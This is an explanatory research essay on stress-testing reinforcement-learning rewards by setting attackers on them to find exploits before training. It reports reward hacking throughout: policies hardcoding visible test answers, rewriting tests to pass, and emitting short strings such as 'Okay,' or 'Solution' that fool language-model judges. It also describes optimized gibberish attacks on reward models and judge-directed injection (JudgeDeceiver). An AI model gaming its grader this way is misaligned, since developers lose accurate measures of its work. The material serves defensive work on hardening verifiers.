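# Stress-testing reward functions with optimizers stronger than the policy being trained

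## What a stress test of a reward does, and why a weak trial run can miss exploits

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model in training is the policy, and the rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. AI developers use this method to teach language models to write code, solve mathematics problems and operate software. Its well-known weakness is that the score only stands in for what the designers want, which is the true objective. The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward, and it is nearly always simpler than the true objective because a computer has to score every output without using much compute. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs, describes the two as "correlated but never identical".

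An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without meeting the true objective. Reward hacking is a policy's use of exploits, whether it learned them in training or first shows them at test time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all possible policies, a proxy that doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. So for practical purposes every reward has exploits, and what matters is whether an optimizer will find them.

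Designers usually check a new reward with a pilot run, a small or short training run whose outputs somebody inspects before the full run, called the target run. In a stress test, they also run an attacker against the reward. The attacker is a search procedure, model or agent that looks for exploits and optimizes harder than the pilot's policy can. If it finds any, the designers can harden the reward, meaning that they repair it so that the known exploits no longer earn anything.

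### Graders and how they fail

The grader is whatever assigns the proxy reward, and there are two main kinds. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human or AI preferences to score outputs for which nobody has a formula. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of a question that calls for a reward model. A verifier is a program, such as a test suite or an answer checker, that decides whether an output earns reward.

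In one coding task, a policy must write a function that counts the ways to colour a grid with three colours so that no two neighbouring cells match. The prompt shows the right answers for three example grids. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports an output that hardcodes those answers, returning 3 for a 1-by-1 grid, 6 for a 1-by-2 grid, 580,986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for any other grid. In the paper's training set-up, an output earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the full hidden test suite, typically dozens of cases, or a much weaker check that ran only the visible examples. The hardcoded function passed the weaker check, so it earned the same reward as a correct solution. A wrong output that the grader accepts, like this one, is called a false positive.

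*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that clearly separates the proxy reward from the true reward. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can also edit the file that holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An attempt counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, for instance because the policy rewrote the test to always pass. In most real tasks the true reward is impractical to compute, so exploits are easy to overlook.

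Reward models fail more gradually. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized outputs against a small model, the scores the large model gave those outputs first rose, then fell.

Some verifiers fall between the two kinds because they leave part of the decision to a language model. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had such a verifier. When its developers used the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and produced false positives. The developers caught this only because they ran the training, and they fixed it by adding a style check.

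### What on-policy training reinforces

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from outputs it has just sampled. At each step it samples a batch, often with many outputs per prompt, and the grader scores them. The update makes outputs that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. To make this comparison, GRPO, the algorithm Deng and colleagues used in their runs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

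In an example batch of sixteen attempts at the grid problem, all compile. Fifteen give wrong answers and earn 0.5, and one hardcodes the visible examples and earns 3.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the hardcoded attempt gets a push of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of those fifteen had solved the problem honestly, the hardcoded attempt would get only +0.9, the same as each honest solution. An exploit therefore gains most on problems the policy cannot yet solve. If no attempt in the batch contains the exploit, the update does not reinforce it, however much reward it would have earned.

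### Why a pilot can look clean

Suppose an exploit appears in a share p of a policy's outputs. The chance of seeing it at least once in N outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.00001, a pilot of 20,000 outputs has about an 18% chance of containing the exploit, while a target run of 2 million outputs will almost surely contain it, about twenty times on average. Even if the exploit does appear in the pilot, it will most likely appear only once. Someone would have to notice that one output, because it would change the average reward too little to see.

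The formula assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt, but prompts differ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied bad behaviour in deployed models and gave each query i its own probability p_i, so that the risk over n queries becomes 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). Much of that risk often comes from the few queries with the largest p_i. A pilot that covers few prompts is therefore more likely to miss an exploit than the formula suggests. Suppose the exploit occurs in 1% of outputs on one prompt in a set of a thousand and never on the others, which again averages 0.00001. A pilot that takes 200 outputs from each of 100 prompts has a one in ten chance of including the right prompt, and about a 9% chance of finding the exploit. Taking 20 outputs from each of the thousand prompts would bring that chance back to 18%.

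Jones and colleagues also showed that rare events can be forecast before they occur. They estimated p_i for a small set of queries, fitted a curve to the ten largest values and extrapolated. In 86% of their misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their model stayed frozen, though, and the queries came from one distribution.

The calculation above holds p fixed, but in on-policy training p changes after the first few hits, because each hit that scores above average makes the next more likely. Prime Intellect watched a planted exploit climb from 0.16% of outputs to nearly half within 100 steps. The fixed-p formula therefore estimates fairly well when an exploit first appears, but not how common it becomes. Deng and colleagues define an exploit's onset, the training step at which it becomes common, as the first step where at least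 half of the outputs hack. They found that onset shifts with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of outputs per prompt, and that more outputs per prompt can make it earlier. So a pilot run that uses a lower-compute recipe is shorter than the target run and also samples from a different process.

A weak policy may also be unable to carry out the exploit, even with unlimited samples. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks of different sizes to control a car joining a simulated highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged, slowing the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, which left its passengers stuck but kept the far more numerous cars on the main road moving fast. A pilot with a small network would not have revealed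 this. Pan and colleagues found such sudden changes in four of the nine flawed rewards they built, so a small policy is sometimes a good guide. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters over-optimized their reward models about as much as one of 1.2 billion.

A larger model can miss an exploit that a smaller one finds. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf language models on their number puzzle, all with the same editable test, and only two learned to cheat. One of those two had 3 billion parameters, while models of 7 and 8 billion did not cheat. The exploit is trivial, so lack of ability cannot explain why the other six didn't use it. The researchers then gave those six about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Several now cheated, and one reached a hacking rate above 96%. A developer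 who had run the trial on any of the six before this step would have approved a reward that could easily be exploited. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, similarly reports that Qwen models learned to hack its coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

A rising reward curve also doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proxy reward rose both because the outputs improved and because the policy increasingly exploited the grader's errors. The researchers could separate the two effects only by having a panel of stronger graders score the same outputs, and they note that the panel is not ground truth either.

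### In what senses an attacker can be stronger

The simplest advantage of a stronger optimizer is that it can draw more samples. If an exploit appears in each output with probability p = 0.00001, an attacker needs about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) stress-tests verifiers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls. Plain search, a simple form of reinforcement learning and a limited query budget were all enough to turn realistic bugs into outputs with high reward and low correctness.

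An attacker can also benefit from knowing the grader. A reward model is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can use the gradient to find changes to a text that would raise its score, without waiting for a policy to write the text. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, cites an attack of this kind that edits input tokens directly. It found inputs that a top-ranked reward model scored highest but should have rejected. A pass-or-fail program has no gradient to use, but it does have source code, which a verifier-aware attacker is allowed to read and a blind attacker is not.

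*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference on a set of command-line tasks. It measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of tasks) on which an attacker earns the reward without doing the task. After grading was moved into an isolated sandbox, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 19.9% of attempts without help and in 89.9% when it could read the verifier.

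An attacker can also be a more capable model than the pilot's policy, which matters for exploits that take skill. If the environment is small enough to list every state, the attacker can instead be an exact planner. The planner computes the behaviour that maximizes the proxy reward, so it doesn't matter how rare an exploit is.

Finally, an attacker may be free to go anywhere, while training often keeps a policy close to where it started. KL divergence measures how far a policy's output distribution has moved. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π,

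KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

This is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI notes that if optimization only keeps the outputs in some set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. A policy that produces only the one-in-100,000 exploit is therefore at least 11.5 nats from the starting policy, and one that produces it half the time is at least 5.1 nats away.

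Many training methods maximize the reward minus β times this divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimum, where π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·e^{r(y)/β} and r is the reward. If an exploit earns Δ more reward than ordinary outputs, its odds are multiplied by e^{Δ/β}. The one-in-100,000 exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary outputs only once Δ/β passes 11.5. When β is large, the extra reward from a rare exploit may not outweigh the penalty, but an attacker that optimizes without the penalty will still report the exploit.

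The easiest optimizer to place on this scale is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one the grader scores highest. Rank all outputs by score on a line from 0 to 1. One draw lands anywhere on the line with equal probability, while the best of n draws has density n·u^{n−1} at position u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound, and a close one only when each single output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never passes 0.69 nats however large n grows. A verifier that passes half of a policy's outputs gives the same ceiling, since further draws after the first pass gain nothing.

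Best-of-n can miss a rare exploit even at many nats of KL. With n = 60,000, the draws include the rare exploit only about 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

### Which exploits count

An attacker with the source code and no KL penalty will find exploits that the policy in training might never have written. Researchers disagree about what to do with these exploits. Zeng and colleagues count all of them. They call a verifier hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction, however unlikely any particular policy is to do so. They argue that today's models should prepare environments for more capable future agents.

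The other view counts only the exploits that training would reach. An exploit is reachable if on-policy training from a given starting policy would find and reinforce it. Prime Intellect calls reward hacking a problem of dynamics, because in its experiments the same reward function did or did not produce hacking depending on how learnable the honest task was. Closing loopholes can backfire, as when its researchers added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". The rule forbade the planted exploit word "silver", but it also made the honest task harder, and the exploit spread more readily. On this view, work on unreachable exploits is at best wasted.

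The difficulty is that somebody has to predict reachability before the target run, and the cheapest instrument for predicting it is the pilot run.

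## The worst-case view applied to learned reward models

The worst-case view doesn't require that prediction. Training the target policy will push up whatever score the grader assigns, so a wrong output that scores highly counts as a defect, no matter how it was found.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that when developers use a reward model to train a main system, exploiting the reward model is "part of the training objective". The adversary may be only stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights to strengthen whatever scored well, so the main system need not plot against its grader. Human correction may not help, because the main system can learn to exploit the reward model faster than people can relabel its outputs.

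Most of the essay's evidence comes from outside language. The researchers trained a policy that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They chose Go because they expected the attack to be difficult there, since the point of the game is to withstand an opponent. A reward model learns from ordinary responses and seldom faces an opponent, so it is hard to see why it would be more robust. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the Go attacker was trained only to beat KataGo, while a language model in training starts out fluent and also earns reward for honest answers.

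In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed that a learning system may be a powerful agent while its reward function is a static object that can't respond to attempts to game it. As a remedy, they proposed, but did not build, a reward function that is also an agent and searches for situations that the learning system rates highly but a human would label as bad. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to spot them. They said the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent seeking reward "in a somewhat subtle sense".

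Anyone who builds such an attacker has to decide what counts as a wrong output, because a reward model comes with no specification to check against. The attacker can easily raise the score, but showing that the output is bad requires evidence independent of the score.

### A second reward model as the witness

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, thought human annotators too expensive for this job and used a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, takes a target model R₁ and a comparison model R₂, with scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt x, a threshold T(x) records the average score that R₁ gives to the chat model's own responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on this reward for a response y:

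R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The constant C gives every response below the threshold a lower reward than every response above it. The weight λ is large, with tested values of 8, 10 and 12.

To see why, suppose λ = 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 earns 1 + 20 = 21, while one that R₁ scores at 4 and R₂ at 1 earns 4 − 10 = −6. With λ = 1 both would earn 3, even though R₂ rates the second response above average and so offers no evidence against it. The large weight pushes the attacker toward text that R₂ scores very badly, and the threshold keeps it from producing text that both models score badly. In a test with simulated human preferences, 93% of the full method's attacks succeeded, compared with 16% with equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

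Bukharin and colleagues then filter the large pool of responses produced during training. They keep a response only if R₁ still scores it above T(x) and its gap, R₁ − λ·R₂, is abnormally large. To judge the gap, they sample ordinary responses from the chat model and compute the mean and standard deviation of their gaps. The attack response's z-score, the number of standard deviations its gap lies above that mean, must exceed 1.96. If ordinary gaps were normally distributed, about one ordinary response in forty would exceed this threshold. Without the filter, the 93% fell to 73%.

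The method relies on the assumption that a response is bad when two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in Gao and colleagues' simulated set-up, where a large reward model's score serves as the true quality. They trained two small reward models on the large model's labels, changing only the random order of the data. On ordinary responses, disagreement between the small models was almost uncorrelated with true quality (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their quality.

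The likely reason is that both models learned from the same preferences. On text like their training data, those preferences determine both scores, apart from small differences that are noise. On unfamiliar text, the preferences don't constrain the scores, and the two models extrapolate differently. A very large disagreement therefore indicates unfamiliar text, and text far from the responses that people preferred is usually poor. This is also why the researchers advise against simply penalizing disagreement during ordinary training, where most disagreements are small and carry little information.

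The researchers then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark. An attack counted as a success if the target model scored the attack response above an ordinary response and a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people, who did not know which method produced which response, judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged 128. For comparison, they ran ordinary training against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

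| Target reward model | What the attacker found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Overlong ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

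The paper summarizes these results as success rates above 80%. The largest model's result was slightly lower, but the difference is within the standard error of about six points. The 24% from Llama 405B is more troubling, because human judges recognized the same attack 83% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks fool language-model judges as well as reward models. If they are right, a developer who asks a strong language model to confirm suspected exploits will discard many real ones.

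Attacks transferred weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A developer can therefore infer little about one reward model from a clean result on another, and each new model needs its own attack.

To harden the reward model, the researchers take about 1,000 of the filtered responses and pair each one, as the rejected answer, with a better-than-average ordinary response to the same prompt. They add these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and policies trained on the hardened models improved for longer before they began to hack. The two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 GPU-hours for ordinary training to 672.

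Exploits may remain even after the attack stops working. Adv-RM's formula gives the attacker a very low reward for a bad response that both models score highly, so training steers the attacker away from errors that reward models share. Such errors are probably common, because developers train reward models on similar preferences from similar annotators, and a fluent, confident, wrong answer could score highly on all of them. The paper acknowledges this limitation but offers no solution.

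### Searching outside natural language

Adv-RM's attacker begins as a chat model, so most of what it writes stays close to language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to remove that restriction. A language model produces text by picking numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Each number stands for a fragment of text called a token, and a decoder turns the numbers into text. TOMPA changes what the numbers stand for.

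The attack turns the attacker's output into a jumble before the reward model scores it, in one of two ways. In the first, the attacker is Qwen3-8B and the target is a reward model built on Llama, which has a different vocabulary. The Llama decoder receives the attacker's token IDs unchanged, so a sensible sentence becomes a string of unrelated fragments. In the second, attacker and target share a vocabulary, and a random shuffle, fixed before training starts, replaces each token ID with another. GRPO then uses the reward model's score to adjust the attacker's probabilities for the tokens it originally picked. The attacker therefore explores in small steps from fluent text, as any policy does, but the reward model receives text that a fluent policy would practically never produce. Training used no KL penalty. The attack needs the target's scores but not its weights. It also needs no second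 reward model to judge the outputs, because anyone can see that they are worthless.

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave reference answers from GPT-5 a mean score of +17.48. After training, the attacker that used mismatched vocabularies averaged +33.64, and 97.6% of its 800 responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The attacker that used the shuffle averaged +43.78, and all 800 of its responses outscored the GPT-5 answers. When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, against 30.63 for the GPT-5 story. The same attacks also worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen, but by smaller margins.

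Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42, and the shuffled text averaged −18.15 before training began, so the reward model correctly gives most gibberish a low score. The search had to find the exceptions that got these scores.

Those exceptions are also fragile. Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatched-vocabulary attacker's responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. Every version up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the longest response that training allowed, the score jumped from about +7 to above +30. The attacker seems to have learned a pattern that raises the score a lot at the length it trained on and very little at shorter lengths.

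### Searching token by token

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the worst outputs. For very short outputs, a developer can be sure of finding them by scoring every possible output. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. They wanted to learn what values the models encode, not to stress-test them, but their method covers every possible one-token answer.

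The researchers found mostly sensible words at the top of the rankings, such as "LOVE" and "freedom", with oddities like "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The bottom included slurs and fragments of code, but also plain references to minority groups, which no reasonable person would consider as bad an answer as "murderers". This is also a grading error, but it would make a policy avoid innocent words rather than exploit bad ones. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "worst" in the question, a few tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored highly on both versions. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to dodge questions.

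A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score one by one. To search longer strings, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to break the safety training of chat models. It starts from a dummy string, uses the reward model's gradient to propose replacements for individual tokens, and repeats. On one small reward model, the best single token for the "greatest thing" question was "LOVE", which scored 4.6. When allowed two or three tokens, the search found "LOVE" with the asterisks that mark bold type, which scored 9.0. For "What is the worst thing ever?" it found a string that ended "This famous response WINS!" Many of the best strings were ungrammatical, which the researchers say probably distinguishes the reward model from the language model that a developer would train on it.

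### Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can use a general language model as a judge. The judge usually sees a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs "Yes" or "No". It is easy to establish that an attacker's response is wrong in this setup, because the attacker can submit one that contains no answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested LLM judges with ten strings called master keys: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, and openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:" in several languages. On a set of questions from many subjects, the average key fooled LLaMA3-70B on 66% of questions and Qwen2.5-72B on 51%. The strongest judges did far better. GPT-4o accepted the average key 10% of the time, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%, so the paper's warning about leading proprietary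 models holds mainly for particular strings and datasets. Larger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor a majority vote reliably helped.

A search finds many more strings that fool a judge than a list of ten contains. JudgeDeceiver, an early optimized attack that the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) names as the first of its kind, planted instructions for the judge in the text. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for strings that a policy might write without trying to attack anything. Given a question, their program uses the judge model itself to find the tokens most likely to begin a solution, extends the top candidates to at most seven tokens, and keeps those that change the judge's "No" to "Yes". They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations at least one string in the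 resulting pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. With Qwen3-30B as judge, the string "Okay," was enough to get 85% of the wrong answers accepted on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

These figures are worst cases in two ways. An attack counts as successful if any of up to several hundred strings works, whereas the median single string fooled a judge about 30% of the time. The string also replaces the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead appended it to a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge (a specialized judge built on Llama), 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

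Even so, the searches show that a judge can resist a fixed list of attacks and still be vulnerable to others. In these tests Omni-Judge accepted almost none of the ten master keys, but it accepted something from the larger pool on more than 96% of questions in three of the four datasets. (Zhao and colleagues had seen the same judge accept one key on 54% of questions, so the wording of the prompt probably matters too.) Zhao and colleagues had hardened a judge by training it on 20,000 empty opening sentences labelled "No". It then rejected nearly all the keys but still accepted something from the larger pool on 2% to 10% of questions. Attacks on General-Verifier, another specialized judge, had success rates under 4% until strings that imitated the markers of its chat format reached 32% on MATH.

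### Would a policy ever write such text?

One objection to much of this evidence is that a fluent policy will never write gibberish, so training cannot reinforce it. Suppose such a policy gave each token of a 2,048-token TOMPA attack a probability of 1 in 128,000, the same as a uniform draw from its vocabulary, or about 11.8 nats per token. The whole output would have a probability of roughly e^−24,000. The attack's reward is about 26 points higher than that of a GPT-5 answer, so under a KL penalty it would score higher only if β were below about 0.001. The attack's true distance from the policy is smaller because the attack repeats itself, and a language model soon assigns high probability to a recurring string. But the distance is probably still far more than the 11.5 nats of a one-in-100,000 exploit.

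Some researchers who run these searches accept part of this. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings interact with KL limits in training. Li and colleagues say that a real policy would never sample the strings that gradient attacks produce, and they restrict their own search for that reason. They measure likelihood by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses from at each token. Gradient attacks produce strings with a perplexity between a million and a hundred million, while Li and colleagues' strings stay below about a hundred. For a five-token string, a perplexity of a million means a probability of 10^−30, and a perplexity of ten means one in 100,000, which is well within a target run's reach. However, these likelihoods come from the judge, and the policy in training may be a different model.

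Adv-RM's own comparison also gives the critics some support. Ordinary training against the same reward models, continued well past its best point, fooled them on only 18% to 24% of pairs by human judgement. In the simulated setting, many of its outputs were good responses with quirks such as too much formatting.

Those who hold the worst-case view reply that many of the exploits are not gibberish. A policy could easily stop using punctuation, repeat its prompt or begin with "Okay," and some exploits were found during training. Zhao and colleagues looked for master keys only after one of their own training runs had collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, with little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge was rewarding them.

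They can also say that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to where a long run ends, because a policy moves as it learns. TOMPA used standard GRPO updates at a small learning rate, and the average score rose from −18 to +44. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the shuffle had already put the attacker's starting point among gibberish, and a policy whose words reach the grader unscrambled does not start there.

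Their third reply is that the grader may be reused in later runs, after the policy it was built for has been replaced. Zeng and colleagues give the same reason for counting every exploit in a verifier. The distance that protects a reward model from the current policy under the current KL penalty depends on the training recipe, and the next team may change that recipe without rechecking the reward model.

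Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 attack examples. They found that adding more made the policies trained on the reward model worse, and attributed this to the examples being too similar. If this limit applies generally, hardening a reward model against every attack has a drawback, because each example of text that no policy would write takes the place of an example of a likelier exploit.

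## The worst-case view applied to programmatic verifiers

The objection that a fluent policy would never write the text a stronger optimizer finds is weaker for programmatic verifiers. An output usually has to parse or run before a verifier can accept it, so the wrong outputs that pass tend to be short answers and working scripts that a policy might well write.

A verifier is also software, with ordinary bugs. It has to find the answer in the policy's output, convert it into a form it can compare, run any code without hanging, and turn the result into a reward. A mistake at any of these steps can cause the verifier to reward a wrong output.

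Most programmatic verifiers return only pass or fail, so an attacker whose exploit nearly works gets no sign that it is close. But exploits are easier to confirm. Adv-RM needed a second reward model to show that a high-scoring response was bad, whereas the developer of a verifier can run extra tests or a stricter program and see whether the output still passes. One exploit may also work on many tasks, because developers often grade hundreds of tasks with the same harness, the shared code that launches the tests and records the results. For the same reason, one repair to the harness protects every task that uses it.

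### Fuzzing a verifier

Engineers often test software by fuzzing it, which means feeding it large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray fuzzes three kinds of verifier. One checks the final answer to a maths problem, one checks tool calls (structured messages a model sends to make another program act), and one checks short Python functions.

For each kind, Ray wrote a loose verifier with bugs that a hurried engineer might leave in, and a strict one without them. The loose maths verifier takes the first number it finds as the answer, so a response passes if it mentions the right number and then concludes with a wrong one. The loose tool-call verifier checks that the required fields exist but not what they contain. The loose code verifier runs only the visible tests and passes a program that prints the expected text instead of returning the right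 value.

A generator then produces responses in fixed categories. For maths, these include contradictory answers, missing answer markers and loosely rounded numbers. For tool calls, they include wrong tool names and duplicate fields. For code, they include hardcoded tests and infinite loops. Each response is labelled correct or incorrect, and both verifiers grade it. If the loose verifier accepts a response that the strict one rejects, the developer may have found a specific bug. A developer with a good strict verifier might train on it directly, so the comparison is most useful when the strict verifier is too slow for training or rejects too many valid formats.

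Across ten runs with different random selections, the loose verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray then repaired the loose verifiers one step at a time and counted the wrong responses that still passed.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted at first | Still accepted after each repair, in order |
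|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictory answers: 28. Tighten the numeric tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the tool's name: 374. Check the argument values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Require an exact object: 0 |
| Code | 55 of 100 | Check return values instead of printed text: 26. Add hidden tests: 0 |

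The check for contradictory answers removed nothing, but that doesn't make it useless, because each repair can only remove what the earlier ones left. Applying the repairs in a different order would change how much each one removes.

Ray also measured how many queries a search needs to find an exploit using only the reward. Each trial drew from a fixed pool of response templates. The search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. These results mostly reflect how common exploits are in the pool. If each query were an independent draw, a 94% chance of success within two queries would mean that about three-quarters of the maths templates earned undeserved reward. The experiment therefore has little bearing on the one-in-100,000 exploits that a pilot run misses.

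Ray planted the bugs, chose categories that trigger them and wrote strict verifiers that catch them, so the strict versions' perfect record follows from the design. The tasks are toy problems, such as reversing a string or scheduling an event. A small replay on three open-source checkers gave milder results. The maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the prose but not in the final-answer format that Ray's rules require. Another developer might accept such answers, so whether this is an exploit depends on the specification. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third checker could not parse any of its 80 tool calls, so its lack of false accepts is uninformative.

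A false-positive rate also doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a verifier passes one wrong output in a hundred. If it does so at random, no wrong behaviour earns more than any other on average, so the policy has no exploit to learn. If it always passes the same kind of wrong output, training can reinforce that kind until it becomes common. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded verifiers while scoring every output with an exact one. Training on one lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and the policy exploited another lenient verifier with a different structure even more.

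### Attacking real tasks before training

With real tasks, nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so the attacker has to invent the exploits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to do this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects in which each project's own tests decide whether a patch fixes the bug. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for wrong patches that would pass and ran each one in the task's container. After one round, the tests for 9 of 49 tasks had accepted a wrong patch. After two more rounds, in which the model could read the logs of its failures, the number rose to 14. The audit cost about six dollars in model fees. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, wrong patches passed in a single round on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result.

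A curator could use such a list to repair or drop weak tasks before training. But the run establishes only that a patch passes. Whether the patch is wrong depends largely on whether the model followed its instruction to write a wrong one.

Rajan also looked for signs that models already benefit from the weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models solved the 14 flagged tasks more often than the other 35. The gap was 26 percentage points before adjusting for human ratings of difficulty and 14 after, so difficulty clearly matters. The adjusted gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because every model attempted the same 49 tasks and the flagged ones all come from two projects. If those tasks are easier in a way the human ratings missed, nearly every model would show the same gap.

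*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an agent that audits whole benchmarks. Its developers sorted past incidents of reward hacking into a taxonomy of recurring flaws. BenchJack uses this taxonomy to analyse a benchmark, then builds a working exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any of the problems. It can also run in a loop that finds a flaw, patches it and searches again. The developers argue for scanning in advance because monitoring reveals a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. Rajan credits them with 45 confirmed exploits across eight major agent benchmarks.

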